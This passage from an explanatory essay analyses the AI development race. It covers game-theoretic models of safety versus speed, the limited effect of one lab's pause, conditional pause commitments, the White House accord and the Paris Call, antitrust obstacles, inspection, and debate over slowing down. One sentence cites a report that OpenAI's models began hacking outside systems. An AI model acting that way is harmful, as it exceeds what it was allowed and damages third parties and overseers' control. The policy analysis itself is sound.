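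The result is easy to derive when the teams know one another's capabilities. Measure safety from 0 to 1, so that a winner with safety *s* avoids disaster with probability *s*, and the leader's advantage *d* on the same scale. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity. It will let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety. With an advantage of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the advantage or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 percent.

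This leader knows exactly how close its rival is and cuts corners accordingly, whereas the lab in the two-lab example continues because it is unsure of its rival. The leader's behavior helps explain the finding, mentioned near the start, that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. The model also supports Amodei's belief that a careful lab should have a lead. It also suggests a different kind of pledge, the *windfall clause*, which is a promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. A team that expects a share of those profits has less reason to mind losing.

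The newer model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is closer to the two-lab example. The only stable outcome is for both players to develop unsafely when doing so carries a risk of disaster below about 51.5 percent, and for both to develop safely when the risk is above about 92 percent. Between those levels, either outcome can persist, depending on what the players expect of each other. With the same payoffs, a player facing a 60 percent risk should develop safely only if the other is more than 68 percent likely to do so. At a 70 percent risk, that threshold falls to 40 percent.

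Players with these payoffs would race at the one-in-four risk that Amodei has estimated, but they lose only their own winnings in a disaster. Someone who also cared about everyone else's lives would stop at a much lower risk. In the experiment, falling behind also drove unsafe development, so asking a careful lab to give up its lead could make it less careful.

### What one lab's pause buys

Suppose the leading lab will reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15. If the leader pauses for two months, the capability arrives two months later. If it pauses for six, the capability arrives only three months later, because the rival gets there first. As a first approximation, a pause by the leader delays the capability by the length of the pause or of the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by a lab that is behind doesn't delay it unless other labs copy the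 pause.

How long several labs can pause together depends on their lead over the best group outside the agreement. By Amodei's account of those leads, one American lab can pause for a few months at most, and all of them together for perhaps a year before Chinese labs catch up. A longer pause would have to include China.

By this rule, Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining could postpone dangerous capabilities by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, or about 6 percent of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly. The two figures differ because the rule assumes that a paused lab makes no progress. Anthropic stopped one stage of one model's training while its research continued, so the run that starts in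 January can use what its researchers have learned in the meantime.

The project expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In his November essay, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research slips by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work slips by |
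|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that labs apply the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay can exceed a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but it stays modest because researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so they can't confirm each other, but neither is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

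Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the November essay, he revised the slower speed to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably and considers it good practice for longer ones. A small pause could also have a larger effect if it persuades rivals to follow.

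### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional commitments are meant to solve the problem of pausing alone. Suppose a lab promises to pause if, and only if, its rival verifiably does the same. The worst it can get is 2, the same as if it had made no promise. If both labs promise, each gets 4. This works even when a lab would get 5 by continuing alone, provided that its partner can catch the cheating and resume work in time. If *c* is the chance of being caught, a cheating lab gets 5(1 − *c*) + 2*c* on average, which is less than 4 when *c* is above 1/3. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they sometimes miss it.

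Anthropic's June proposal and Michaël Trazzi's demand to Google DeepMind both relied on promises to stop if other labs stop. Each lab can keep such a promise without ever stopping, by waiting for another lab to go first, so the promise needs a date and an agreed description of what has to stop. A single refusal can also release everyone from the promise, as Joliot's did in 1939.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy went further than this. It committed the company to pausing if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever other companies did. In the example, that promise obliged Anthropic to accept the 0 if nobody followed. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety later criticized it for doing so.

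But a rival who believes an unconditional promise can be sure that *p* is 1, which a conditional promise can't guarantee. The rival will then pause as well if continuing alone is worth 3, but will take advantage by continuing if it is worth 5. Anthropic's change is sensible if the value is 5 and a loss if it is 3. Either way, the change made the company's later promises harder to believe, because no outsider could hold it to the earlier one. The November delay shows that Anthropic will still sometimes pause alone, but a rival can't plan around a decision that Anthropic announces only after making it.

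### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a board committee should oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

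The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start."

Because all the leading American labs signed the accord, none falls behind the others by paying for an auditor, a protection that a lab acting alone doesn't have. The accord also seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it admitted outside assessors in November. But slowing down isn't part of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings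 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could ignore an internal checking team in the same way, unless the auditor or the board intervened.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Accounts differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

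The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." They also promised to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is more specific than anything in the accord, but the signers did not agree on when a lab must shut a model down, and they set no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might help more than the shutdown promise, because an employee is often the first to know that a lab is cheating.

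| Pledge | Who made it | Duty to slow or stop | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy, until February 2026 | One company | Pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | None | A planned oversight committee without legal powers |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list | None, but companies must be able to stop their models | None of its own |
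| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One company | Wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both joint pledges. If the signers of the Paris Call agreed to pause together, they could gain at most the time Google would need to catch up with them.

### Amodei's three steps and competition law

In September, Amodei proposed a plan that would go further. Each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, though Amodei does not insist on this order. In the two-lab example, evaluators make cheating easier to catch, and coordination gives the labs a reason to decide together. The international agreement would deal with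 the remaining rivals.

He warns that some useful forms of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is probably the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like one to fix prices, and a joint pause could look like an agreement among the largest sellers to withhold better products. Concern for safety may not justify such an agreement in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

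Labs have options that carry less antitrust risk than a joint pause. Each can decide on its own to slow down, and sharing safety research is much less risky than agreeing on release dates. Labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but nobody has tested it on a pause in AI training. Congress could resolve the antitrust problem by imposing the same limit on every lab, which would also remove the fear of pausing alone. Campaigners who want a joint pause may therefore need to persuade legislators before labs can safely agree to one.

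### Can anyone check?

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which customers refuse an unsafe team's products if somebody finds out how it made them. The teams share a market in proportion to their speed. Suppose there are two teams, the market is worth 4 in each round, safety costs a team 1, and unsafe work is 50 percent faster. If both teams are safe, each earns 1 per round. A team that secretly cuts corners earns 2.4 if nobody finds out and nothing if somebody does, so cutting corners pays unless the chance of detection is above 58 percent. That is well above the 1/3 in the earlier example, because here a team that is caught loses only one round's income and its partner stays safe. How much inspection is needed therefore depends heavily on what happens to a lab after it is caught.

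Karpf doubts that evaluators who are present by invitation can provide it. He argues that bank examination works because the government requires banks to admit examiners and can impose severe fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic, which advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there, and that evaluators paid the same would depend on people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He thinks the Federal Trade Commission could already hold the industry liable for much more.

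METR has published findings that Anthropic's critics later used, so it isn't captured yet. But Karpf is right that a lab can withdraw an invitation, and is most likely to do so when the evaluators have found something serious. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab.

People also disagree about what evaluators should measure. Lifland's group would replace the capability thresholds that Amodei favors with a cap on the computing power that labs may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use more easily than they can judge whether a model that has crossed a threshold is safe enough. But as methods improved, labs could do more under the same cap, and the cap would also restrict harmless research.

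### Whether China has to agree

How much the labs need China's cooperation depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is not much longer than the American lead. His plan would keep export controls on chips to protect that lead while seeking cooperation with Beijing. Lifland expects it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead is not that long, so his group considers an international agreement close to essential.

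The group proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would give up part of the American lead in the hope of changing *p*. It might work if the Chinese government privately fears losing control of AI, but it would fail if Beijing saw the pause as an opportunity.

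Under a treaty, the largest training runs would be relatively easy to check because they need huge data centers that are hard to hide. Research done on smaller numbers of chips would be much harder to check, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September involves no such checks, though its staff would at least know one another if an agreement became possible.

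### Is slowing down feasible, and is it worth it?

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people give up on restraint too quickly. Societies have held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Grace also questions the comparison with an arms race. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who build it, winning the race is worth nothing, and people have reason to stay out even without an international treaty. Her argument implies that the 5 in the two-lab example is a mistake.

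Her examples show that large incentives don't make a technology inevitable. But most of them involved regulators or a hostile public, and few of the companies expected their product to transform the whole economy. Her argument about payoffs also works only on people who share her view of the danger. An executive who believes that careful engineering will probably make AI safe can hear the whole argument and still value the prize at 5.

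Other people think slowing down would be wrong even if everyone agreed to do it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented from Amodei's call in September. He has an obvious interest in selling chips, but the argument against delay doesn't depend on his motives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. A delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so on these invented figures, lowering it by less than a tenth of a point would be enough to justify the year's delay. People who think extinction is a real possibility will find that easy to reach, while those who think the danger is imaginary, or that researchers would waste the extra year, will expect the delay to cause six million deaths without making anyone safer.

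Opponents also argue that a pause may only postpone progress. Chipmakers would keep improving their products in the meantime, so labs could advance suddenly when the pause ended, with less time to notice problems. A gradually rising cap on computing power would avoid the worst of this, but some authority would have to monitor every large data center for years, and critics of a pause consider that power dangerous in itself.
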